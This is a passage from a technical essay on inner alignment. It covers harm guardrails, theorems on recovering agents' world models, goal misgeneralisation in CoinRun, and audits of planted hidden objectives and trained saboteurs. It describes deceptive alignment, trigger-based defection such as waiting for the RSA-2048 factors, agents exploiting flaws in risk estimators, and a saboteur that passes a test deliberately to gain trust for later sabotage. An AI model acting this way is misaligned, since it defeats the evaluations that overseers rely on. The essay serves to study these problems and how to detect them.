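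Even if harm is defined correctly, the guardrail may learn a different definition. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts recorded harm. Both make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so collecting more accurate records can't show which is right. If someone tampers with the records, the data begin to favour the theory that predicts recorded harm, which is the wrong one. The same ambiguity exists between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator.

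A cautious guardrail can respond without resolving the ambiguity. If $\rho$ is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the records first fail. If the true theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, it may discard the true theory.

The imitator and the agents in Plaut and colleagues' work need no written definition, because the person they ask is the standard. They therefore inherit that person's mistakes, as an evaluation simulator does.

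### If help is late or computation is too expensive

Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding high-stakes applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists. But even a good mentor may be slow. A self-driving car at speed can't wait for an answer, and stopping may be dangerous. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* worried that if many systems met the same unfamiliar situation at once, all the safe ones might stop and ask together, leaving people without their help when they needed it most.

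The exact computations are impractical. The imitator can choose from all programs that run in linear time, but it would have to weigh an enormous number of them. The agent in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues compares a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class. For a class of VC dimension 10 and a million steps, the standard upper bound on the size of such a set is about $10^{76}$. The computation in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With two actions and 100 simulated outcomes for each, looking ahead ten steps takes about $10^{23}$ simulations.

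Researchers hope to replace these calculations with neural networks trained to approximate them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that more training or more samples should bring these approximations closer to the correct weights. However, the guardrail is most important in unfamiliar situations, where trained networks are least reliable. Bengio and colleagues list correcting these errors as an open problem, and add that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent that searches for actions with high value and low estimated risk will tend to find those whose risk the network underestimates, even if it does not intend to deceive anyone.

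## Whether capable agents contain a recoverable world model

An observer who knew what an agent expects from each of its actions would not need to allow for every world model that fits the training data. In the medical example, knowing whether the hospital's system has model A or model B is enough to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who take the second drug. Several theorems published since 2024 show that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent reveals a world model. Whether they help bound behaviour depends on their definition of capability and on how much the observer must already know about the agent's goal.

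### Low regret under many shifts

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes a single decision and has a utility function known to the observer. Experimenters may apply any local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, such as fixing it, flipping it or leaving it unchanged. They can also hide some of the agent's inputs, or pick at random among several interventions with known probabilities. The agent is told which mixture of interventions is in force and must respond without further training.

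If the agent responds optimally to every such mixture, then in almost all environments its policies determine the exact causal graph and joint distribution of the variables that influence utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture, they determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these shifts.

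Levine explains the proof using the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that an infection is either bacterial ($X = 1$) or viral ($X = 0$). Treatment 1 cures only bacterial infections, treatment 0 cures only viral ones, and utility is 1 for a cure. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that an infection is bacterial. The experimenters make the infection viral with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. An optimal agent chooses treatment 1 as long as $(1-q)p > 0.5$. If it switches to treatment 0 at $q = 0.375$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

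To find causes, the experimenters can repeat the test while forcing another variable $W$, such as a recent hospital stay, first to 1 and then to 0. If the agent switches at $q = 0.375$ when $W = 1$ and at $q = 1/6$ when $W = 0$, its choices imply probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, so $W$ must influence the type of infection.

An agent with some regret may switch a little too early or too late. At the switching point, the cure rates of the two treatments can differ by at most $\delta$, so $p$ lies between $(1-\delta)/(2(1-q))$ and $(1+\delta)/(2(1-q))$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the two ranges are 0.76 to 0.84 and 0.57 to 0.63. They don't overlap, so the observer can still tell that $W$ matters. With $\delta = 0.15$, the ranges are 0.68 to 0.92 and 0.51 to 0.69, which overlap, so the observer can no longer tell whether $W$ matters. As $\delta$ grows, weak causal links are the first to disappear from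 the recovered model.

The theorem excludes environments in which a variable's influence does not affect expected utility, for instance because it changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. It also requires that some change in the environment would alter the best decision. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not influence the environment variables on which utility depends. This excludes a mouse in a maze, whose moves determine where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such mediated tasks, because the restriction mainly simplifies their proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan address this case in *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

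These theorems assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent with a causal model could plan without this knowledge by keeping a joint belief about the state of the world and the shift that produced it.

### Success at many goals in one environment

The second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025; also circulated as *General agents need world models*) considers an agent that receives a goal as an instruction. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a key and then a door, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable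 chance.

Suppose the observer wants to know the probability $P$ that pressing a certain button lights a lamp. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals:

- Start with action $a$, and then have the lamp light at most $k$ times in $N$ presses.
- Start with action $b$, and then have the lamp light more than $k$ times in $N$ presses.

The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. When $k$ is small, an optimal agent chooses the second goal, and it switches to the first when $k$ reaches the median number of successes, which is close to $NP$. If it switches at 70 out of 100 presses, $P$ is about 0.7. Each press needs two sub-goals, one for pressing the button and one for the outcome, so a goal with $N$ presses has depth $n = 2N+1$. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

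$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

Even an agent that usually fails reveals a lot if its goals are long enough. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $P = 0.5$, 1,000 presses limit the error to 0.05. But rare events can be missing from the model. If $P$ is 0.001, an optimal agent with 1,000 presses gives an error bound of about 0.001, as large as the probability itself. So the agent could have a low failure rate and still be badly wrong about how often an action causes a rare disaster.

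The theorem applies to any architecture and training method, and the observer needs to see only the agent's choices. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, that every state can lead to every other, and that the agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to relax the last two conditions.

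An agent's pursuit of goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action reveals nothing about its world model. Richens and colleagues show this by constructing an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are. The system in the medical example makes one decision per patient and sees the result at once, so this method would not recover its world model from its ordinary work.

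The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's dynamics, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to plan.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Richens and colleagues state their assumption for all goals up to a given depth, although their proof uses only a small set of them. Lu, Wu and colleagues argue in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that an imperfect agent can't stay within a uniform failure rate over all goals if the goals may be arbitrarily long. They consider deterministic policies without memory. Suppose such a policy achieves some goal with 95% of the best achievable probability. If the goal is instead to do the same thing 14 times, returning to the start each time, the policy achieves it with $0.95^{14}$, or about 49%, of the best achievable probability. With enough repetitions, its failure rate exceeds any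 limit below 1.

The proof assumes that the policy handles each repetition the same way it handled the single goal. It may not apply to an agent that receives the whole sequence as its instruction, since that agent might act differently. The proof doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, because that theorem fixes a maximum depth.

Lu and colleagues respond by certifying individual transitions. Their observer asks the agent to choose between exactly $k$ successes in $n$ attempts and exactly $k+1$. An optimal agent prefers the smaller number once $(k+1)/(n+1)$ exceeds $P$, which places $P$ in one of $n+1$ equal intervals. The estimate is the middle of that interval. For a failure rate $\delta$ below 0.5, its error is at most

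$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

With $n = 19$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $P = 0.5$, the first term is about 0.028 and the second about 0.014, so the error is at most about 0.042. The actual error is smaller, at 0.025, because an agent that meets the condition can only switch at $k = 9$ or $k = 10$, which gives an estimate of 0.475 or 0.525.

For 19 attempts, the 2025 bound gives 0.118. Lu and colleagues report a larger advantage at $n = 100$, where their bound is 0.67% and the 2025 bound is 5.31%. However, they use the same $n$ in both formulas, although it means goal depth in the 2025 formula and the number of attempts in their own proof. If both bounds are calculated for 100 attempts, the 2025 bound falls to about 3.7%.

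Their bound also stops improving as the goals get longer, because the second term doesn't depend on $n$. Neighbouring numbers of successes are almost equally likely, so an agent that may give up 5% of its chances can switch too early or too late by a fixed share of the range. The 2025 method compares "at most $k$" with "more than $k$". When there are many attempts, one of these is much more likely than the other even if $k$ is only slightly away from the median. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $P = 0.5$, the 2025 method gives the better bound after about 1,300 attempts.

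The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input. It uses the agent's choices to calculate a range of probabilities for which those choices would be good enough, and it issues a certificate if the true value lies in that range. Lu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true value from a simulator, logged data or separate measurements. Designers could therefore use the algorithm to check grounding in the training environment, where they can measure transition probabilities, but not in conditions that nobody has measured.

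Without this kind of external check, an observer may mistake an incompetent agent for a competent one with false beliefs. Lu and colleagues prove that if a policy fails too often on a set of goals, there is a false world model under which the policy would meet the required standard on all of them.

### If the observer has the wrong goal in mind

All these methods recover beliefs from performance on known goals, whereas approximate inner alignment leaves the goal uncertain. In the infection example, the observer inferred $p = 0.8$ by assuming that the agent values both kinds of cure equally. Suppose it actually values curing a bacterial infection $v$ times as much as curing a viral one. It then switches when

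$$v\,(1-q)\,p = 1-(1-q)\,p.$$

A switch at $q = 0.375$ fits both $p = 0.8$ with $v = 1$ and $p = 0.4$ with $v = 3$. An observer who assumed the intended objective would conclude that the agent thinks most infections are bacterial, when it thinks most are viral. As Levine notes, an observer cannot recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour without further assumptions.

Representation theorems supply such assumptions. Richens and colleagues discuss two, a classic one by Savage and another by Halpern and Piermont, which show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it maximised expected utility according to some world model. Savage's theorem determines both the agent's utility function and its beliefs, which an observer of an approximately aligned agent would want to know. But it requires the agent's preference order over all actions,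 while a policy shows only which action the agent likes best. Richens and colleagues add that most current systems do not satisfy the axioms.

The resulting world model also need not resemble the real environment. An observer may be able to attribute a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks actions at random. The 2025 theorem avoids this by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment, but it then recovers the environment's actual dynamics, which may differ from the agent's own view of them. To recover the agent's view, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent is consistent, meaning that it does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model. The same procedure then recovers that model, though the observer still has to know the agent's goals.

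An observer with enough control over the environment could sometimes separate an agent's goal from its beliefs. In the infection example, the experimenters could set each patient's type of infection, making it bacterial with probability $m$, and tell the agent the value of $m$. The agent's own estimate $p$ would then not affect its choice. An agent with $v = 1$ changes its decision at $m = 0.5$, and an agent with $v = 3$ changes it at $m = 0.25$. Once the observer knows $v$, they can use the earlier test to find $p$. This works only if the agent believes what it is told about $m$, cares about no variable that the experimenters have overlooked, and acts in the test as it would after deployment. A deceptively aligned agent might act differently in the test.

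In the 2025 setting, the agent receives its goal as an instruction but may pursue something else. Suppose the observer asks about opening a door, which succeeds half the time, but the agent counts how often something red appears, which happens on 70% of attempts. The procedure then returns about 0.7 instead of 0.5. The agent would also fail badly, because when asked to choose between at most 60 and more than 60 successes in 100 attempts, it would choose more than 60, and the door hardly ever opens that often. The theorem excludes this agent by assuming a low failure rate, so it already assumes that the agent roughly follows its instructions within that environment.

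If red objects appear exactly when doors open, the agent passes every test, and the observer recovers the right probability. But even with a perfect world model, the observer still can't tell whether the agent will go to a blue door or a red chair.

### Whether the premise already contains the conclusion

Designers want to know whether an agent's regret will stay low after a distribution shift. Richens and Everitt assume that it stays low under every local intervention on every relevant variable. If this held for the intended objective, and the expected shift were one of those interventions, the assumption would already bound the agent's regret, and designers would not need to extract a world model.

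Training in one environment can't establish the assumption. In the medical example, the training data don't determine whether model A or model B describes the real environment. Suppose the trained agent chooses decision 1 with probability $r$ for patients on the second drug. Its regret is $0.6(1-r)$ if model A is right and $0.4r$ if model B is, so its worst-case regret is lowest at $r = 0.6$, where it is 0.24 under either model. No training method can guarantee a lower regret from these data alone. Richens and Everitt reach the same conclusion about transfer learning, where an agent must apply what it has learned to new conditions: if the training data don't identify the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't be robust.

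The theorem is more useful as a test that an agent can fail, because an agent whose behaviour implies a badly wrong causal model can't have low regret under all the shifts. Extracting the causal model would also add to direct testing if an observer could use an agent's behaviour under some interventions to predict its behaviour under others. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still reveals part of the causal model. But their theorem doesn't establish which part, or whether it would be enough to predict behaviour under an untested shift.

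The 2025 theorem doesn't have this problem, since it assumes success only within a single environment. Its recovered model still applies after some changes, such as when a known state becomes more common in deployment but the transition probabilities stay the same.

However, the model may not predict the effects of a new intervention. Suppose each state records both smoke and fire. The transition probabilities specify how likely each combination is at the next step, but not whether fire causes smoke or smoke causes fire within that step. An observer who had recovered these probabilities perfectly might still not know whether a smoke machine would start a fire. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. The bounds for an intervention do(z) depend on this additional knowledge.

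### Experiments with agents and trained networks

Direct tests of the theorems have used small artificial environments. Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with two hidden binary variables, and examined how errors in the recovered causal model varied with the regret bound. Richens and colleagues used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and used longer records to produce more capable agents.

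Every agent tested failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its world model. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly as one over the square root of the agent's capability, measured as the greatest goal depth at which its average failure rate was at most 4%. Average competence may therefore be enough to recover a world model in practice, at least when the observer knows the goals and the environment is this small.

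Lu and colleagues also used 20 states and 5 actions, and trained ten agents to compare certified transitions with uncertified ones. The average error of the certified estimates fell as goals became longer, while that of the uncertified estimates stayed high. In a larger maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. These agents planned with an explicit model that Lu and colleagues had built from data. The experiments therefore test the certification method, but not whether a network trained without such a model comes to contain one.

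Some evidence on that question comes from a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Richens and Everitt report that it contained a representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is good evidence that the network used the representation. But the network only predicted moves and did not pursue a goal of its own, and the rules of Othello stayed the same.

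Richens and colleagues also warn that such tests may be circular. If researchers identify a world model by checking that the agent responds sensibly to changes in that model, they come close to assuming the robust behaviour they want to explain. It can also be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the extra classifier researchers train to read it.

Vafa and colleagues propose a different test, which checks whether a sequence model respects the rules of its environment. Ghosh (2026) adopts their definition in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. The environment is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A model has recovered it if, after every sequence that leads to a given state, the model gives positive probability to all the moves possible in that state and no others.

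This is much stricter than predicting most moves correctly. The model must allow the same turns at a street corner whichever route led there. A network that has memorised common routes could predict almost every turn in ordinary traffic and still suggest impossible ones after a detour. Real networks usually give every move at least a small positive probability, so applying the definition to them requires some tolerance. The definition also doesn't cover how likely each outcome is or what causes it. Ghosh points out that a model can follow the rules and still fail to distinguish how the environment works from how the agents in it usually behave. For instance, a model trained on traffic might learn to accelerate when the car beside it moves, because both cars usually respond to the same green light.

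Ghosh's experiments suggest that varied training data matter more than the structure built into a network. Ghosh trained world models on three tasks in which several agents coordinate, and replaced a varying share of the agents' expert actions with random ones. More random actions led to more accurate models, and under adversarial policies the error fell by up to a factor of 100. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate causal graphs also made better predictions, but this association disappeared once Ghosh accounted for the share of random actions. With the same data, a network without a causal graph did as well as one with a graph, except when part of the environment was hidden or the layout was new, where the graph helped. A corrupted graph was worse than none. The new layouts come closest to the shifts that concern designers, so built-in structure may still matter for those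 shifts.

A network can also make excellent predictions by modelling something narrower than the environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden state of 0 or 1. One action resets the state at random, the other keeps it fixed, and each step produces a noisy reading of it. An agent could keep the state fixed for any length of time and accumulate evidence without limit, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many belief states.

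Suppose a controller never holds more than twice in a row, so it gets at most three readings between resets. If all readings are equally reliable, only the difference between the number of ones and zeros matters, and this difference takes at most seven values. A network trained on the controller's records could predict them perfectly with a few internal states, without representing anything about a tenth consecutive hold. Finding a compact model inside a network therefore doesn't show that the model covers actions the agent has never taken.

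### What would settle the question

A convincing experiment would use the recovered world model to predict behaviour that was not used to recover it. Researchers could train many networks without built-in world models and deliberately give some of them a proxy goal. A second team, without knowing which goal each agent had, would observe the agents under some interventions and try to recover their goals and world models. It would then predict each agent's decisions under a family of interventions it had not seen.

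If the team made 300 such predictions without a mistake, it could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1% for agents and interventions drawn in the same way. It would also have to do clearly better than simply predicting that each agent will keep favouring the decision it preferred in training. In the medical example, that simple prediction is wrong for only 7 of the 64 possible world models. The most damaging result would be two agents with the same recovered goal and world model that reliably made different decisions, because the recovery would then have missed something that affects behaviour.

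A theoretical answer would have to predict an agent's behaviour under one intervention from its low regret under other interventions, while allowing for some uncertainty about its goal. Levine proposes a more modest first step, which is to find how many experiments would be enough if each revealed only one sampled action. The proof by Richens and Everitt assumes that the observer can query the agent's policy exactly and without limit.

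## Whether the link between inner and intended objectives can be measured

The two-sided bound for an agent with a proxy objective depends on two agreement rates: α, the minimum rate at which the agent approves of good outcomes, and β, the maximum rate at which it approves of bad ones. The values used so far, 0.9 and 0.1, were assumptions and would need to be justified for a real agent.

### What an ideal measurement would take

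Suppose the observer could look up $Y^*$ for any training case. To test α, they would draw cases at random from those with decision $d$, $Z = z$ and $Y = 1$, and check whether $Y^* = 1$. If the true rate were below 0.9, the chance of 29 agreements in a row would be less than $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. So 29 independent checks without a disagreement support an α of at least 0.9 at 95% confidence. If one check shows a disagreement, the observer needs 46 checks in total.

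To rule out $d'$ in favour of $d$, the observer needs α only for good outcomes of $d$ and β only for bad outcomes of $d'$, both at the value $z$ that the intervention will set. Being 95% confident of both rates at once takes 36 checks of each kind, 72 in total, which is a tiny sample for machine learning.

Nobody can look up $Y^*$. The hospital's records include the treatment the system chose and how the biomarker responded, but not whether the result was a success under the system's own concept of disease. More records of the same kind would not supply this information. The observer has to use an indirect method, such as putting the agent in situations where the two objectives favour different actions, questioning it, or examining the network.

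### The coin at the end of the level

The founding experiments used the first substitute. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin in that position, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this result as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

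Agents kept pursuing the wrong goal when the coin never moved in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably, and moving it more often helped further. The proxy was harder to remove in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Even when the cheese could be anywhere within a region around the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In the mouse mazes used to test minimax regret training, levels that separated the goal from the proxy had to make up 1% to 10% of training, so no single threshold seems to apply across tasks.

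CoinRun also shows why the observer must measure the agreement rates outside the training distribution. Let $Y = 1$ if the agent gets the coin and $Y^* = 1$ if it reaches the right-hand end. In the original training levels the two happen together or not at all, so α = 1 and β = 0, and the observer would find perfect agreement however many levels they checked. When the coin is elsewhere, touching it ends the level before the agent reaches the end. The two objectives then never agree about a success, so α = 0. A few checks in such levels would have revealed the problem, but the observer would have had a reason to run them only if they already suspected that the coin's position mattered.

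Success rates are a poor substitute for these checks. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may be due to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, rather than any interest in the coin.

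They also propose a remedy, an algorithm that compares unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels with the training data and constructs two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chooses between them, and the agent trains further on the chosen reward. After this training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check, and it needs images from the new environment before deployment. It also changes the agent's training instead of measuring what the original agent valued.

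### Which goal the agent had

Showing that an agent lacks the intended goal is easier than identifying the goal it has. The CoinRun agents had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found them much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's apparent goal, it would have stopped at the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

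In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned to follow colour. A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), traced such preferences to an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so a network that finds its target through the green channel would detect the gem but not the red line. The choice of channel may depend on the random numbers used to start training. Agreement rates measured on one network may therefore not hold for another trained the same way on the same data.

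*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a behavioural test for whether an agent has a particular goal. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. A CoinRun agent trained with the coin in a fixed place runs to the end even when the coin is guaranteed, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with varied coin positions stops heading for the end if the coin is right in front of it. The test requires that the observer and the agent share a causal model and that the observer can make enough interventions.

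The observer must also think of the right goal to test. In a maze where agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, Langosco and colleagues' agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Few observers would have thought to test for that goal. Language model agents can show a similar attraction to keys. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, but keys with no use also influenced its behaviour.

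### Recovering objectives that researchers planted

Researchers can test methods for finding hidden objectives by planting one in a language model and asking investigators to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found the planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in the reward. Sheshadri and colleagues automated the investigator so that they could repeat the game many times.

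Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, favouring one country's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The models often confessed when asked, so the team also trained them not to. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was correct. The table gives its average success rate with some of the tools it received besides ordinary chat.

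| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up varied prompts in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

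Success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents describing their behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% on models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models.

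An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model's inner and intended objectives agree. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If an audit would detect one 22.2% of the time and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower that chance only to 44%. A detection rate of 58% would lower it to 30%. Any false alarms would make these drops smaller, and the benchmark doesn't measure them because its targets include no unaltered models.

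The benchmark could also overstate or understate how hard a real audit would be. A more capable investigator might do better, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. But they planted each behaviour through narrow additional training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually. Many of the 14 behaviours are also habits of speech rather than objectives in the sense that a bound requires.

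Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a test that did include unaltered behaviour. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor who didn't know which models were which had two hours to examine the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing.

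Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it averaged scores and wrote its overall summary. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide from auditors or to recognise tests, and they leave both cases to future work.

Their models also show how a planted goal can spread beyond its training data. Two of the three sabotaging models were trained only on coding tasks and documents, yet they also sabotaged Anthropic when answering questions. All three showed some sabotage on similarly formatted coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, but hardly any on other unrelated tasks. The learned behaviour was therefore related to both the target of the sabotage and the format of the examples. Someone who knew exactly what the developers had planted would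 still have misjudged where it would appear.

An agent's behaviour may be easier to recover than its objective. In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models try to reconstruct the program that controls another agent from records of its behaviour. They recover a substantial part of the behaviour but are far from solving the task. Running their own experiments helps only the models that can design informative ones. Even imperfect reconstructions help the models devise strategies against the agent. *RevengeBench* leaves agents that conceal their behaviour to later work.

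### Agents that behave well because they are being trained

Deceptive alignment is difficult mainly because the agent conceals what it values, choosing the intended action in every test it believes is part of training. If the observer treats each good action as a check of $Y^*$, the estimate of α approaches 1 as the tests continue, whatever the agent values. The 29 checks assume that the observer sees $Y^*$ itself, but a deceptively aligned agent's actions are not reliable evidence of $Y^*$.

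During the audit, a simulated employee pressed one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs to release another AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the saboteur considered that releasing the model would harm Anthropic, but also that the request might be a test, in which case refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, so it passed if judged by its action alone, and the auditors could see the problem only because it wrote down its reasons. Its training documents had described a motive for sabotage, so the case doesn't show that such reasoning would arise without deliberate training.

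### The 2021 exchange on near-optimal training

Under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, two commenters argued about whether near-optimal performance in training could rule out such an agent. One proposed training a predictor on a wide variety of synthetic environments, generated by a process that favours simple ones, with no data from the real world. The predictor either states probabilities for the possible outcomes or asks the user. Asking earns 0, and making a prediction earns

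$$1-(1-a)\,\max_i \frac{p_i+b}{q_i+b},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of outcome $i$, $q_i$ is the true probability, and $a$ and $b$ are constants between 0 and 1. If $a = 0.1$ and $b$ is negligible, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. A predictor that overstates any outcome's probability by more than about 11% would have done better to ask. The proposer acknowledged that the details were probably not quite right.

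The designers know the true probabilities in a synthetic environment, so they can compare the predictor's score with the best possible one. The proposer argued that a predictor that makes almost no errors there is unlikely to make them in deployment, provided that the real environment is like another draw from the same process. Testing the predictor in $n$ environments, each for as long as the planned deployment, reduces the probability of failure to the order of $1/n$. By the same calculation as for the 29 checks, the designers could be 95% confident after 3,000 runs with no failures that the probability of failure was below 0.1%.

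The other commenter, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimisation, objected that a network trained on this reward might not pursue it. The proposer answered that its score would then fall short of the optimum. The objector said that this isn't true of a deceptively aligned network, which scores well on purpose. More tests can catch a network that misbehaves at random, but not one that waits for a signal the designers can't produce. The example signal was the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has found them. A network could easily check factors shown to it, but the designers can't show it the correct ones during training. Internet text would also provide more ordinary clues, such as the current year.

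The proposer pointed out that the synthetic environments contain no such clues. If deployment is another draw from the same process, the network cannot tell it apart from training. The objector doubted that a system trained this way could compete with others, and expected the effects of synthetic training to be outweighed once developers also trained it on real data. The objector also thought that training might produce deceptive agents more easily, because almost any long-term goal can motivate good behaviour in training, whereas an agent that behaves well without deception has to represent the whole intended objective, which may be complicated. The proposer replied that the objective in this case, the reward above, was simple.

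By the end, both agreed that the difficulty was the assumption that deployment is a draw from the training process. The objector seriously doubted that this assumption could apply in practice. The proposer's argument is valid if the assumption holds, but the assumption also means that deployment isn't outside the training distribution. For systems that learn from internet text and can consider whether a request is a test, the objector's description seems more accurate.

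### Evidence from inside the network

Examining a network's internal activity might provide checks that don't depend on how the agent chooses to behave. Such checks work best for showing that a goal is absent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Asking improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin. An agent that doesn't represent the coin can't be pursuing it, so an observer could rule out that goal without testing the agent on levels where the coin has been moved.

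Finding a representation of the intended objective inside an agent does not prove that the agent pursues it. In *Deceptive Alignment*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues suggest that enough varied training may lead an agent to represent the intended objective fully without adopting it. A deceptively aligned agent needs that knowledge to score well in training. An observer would also have to show that the representation determines what the agent aims for.

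*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner, 2023) partly achieved this. It located internal signals that tracked the network's goals in a maze and redirected the network without retraining it. However, the signals were redundant and spread through the network, which pursued several goals depending on the context. An observer would therefore need the agreement rates for the context that the intervention creates. Reading the wrong component can also mislead. For example, an observer relying on the CoinRun critic's estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the permeable wall.

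In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, tools that examine or alter the network's internal activity were most useful on the easier models. Among models trained on documents, five such tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confessing was weaker, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points when that training was stronger. Making models more "honest" often led them to admit to misalignment they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. In a model that cheated on coding tests, one tool revealed activity related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator failed to work out what this meant.

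An imperfect tool could still supply the missing assumption if the observer knew its error rate. Suppose a probe reports whether $Y^* = 1$ in each case. Among cases with $Y = 1$, it reports approval in a share $r$. It also wrongly reports approval in at most a share $f$ of those where in fact $Y^* = 0$. Then $r$ is at most $\alpha + (1-\alpha)f$, where α is the true agreement rate, and so

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{r-f}{1-f}.$$

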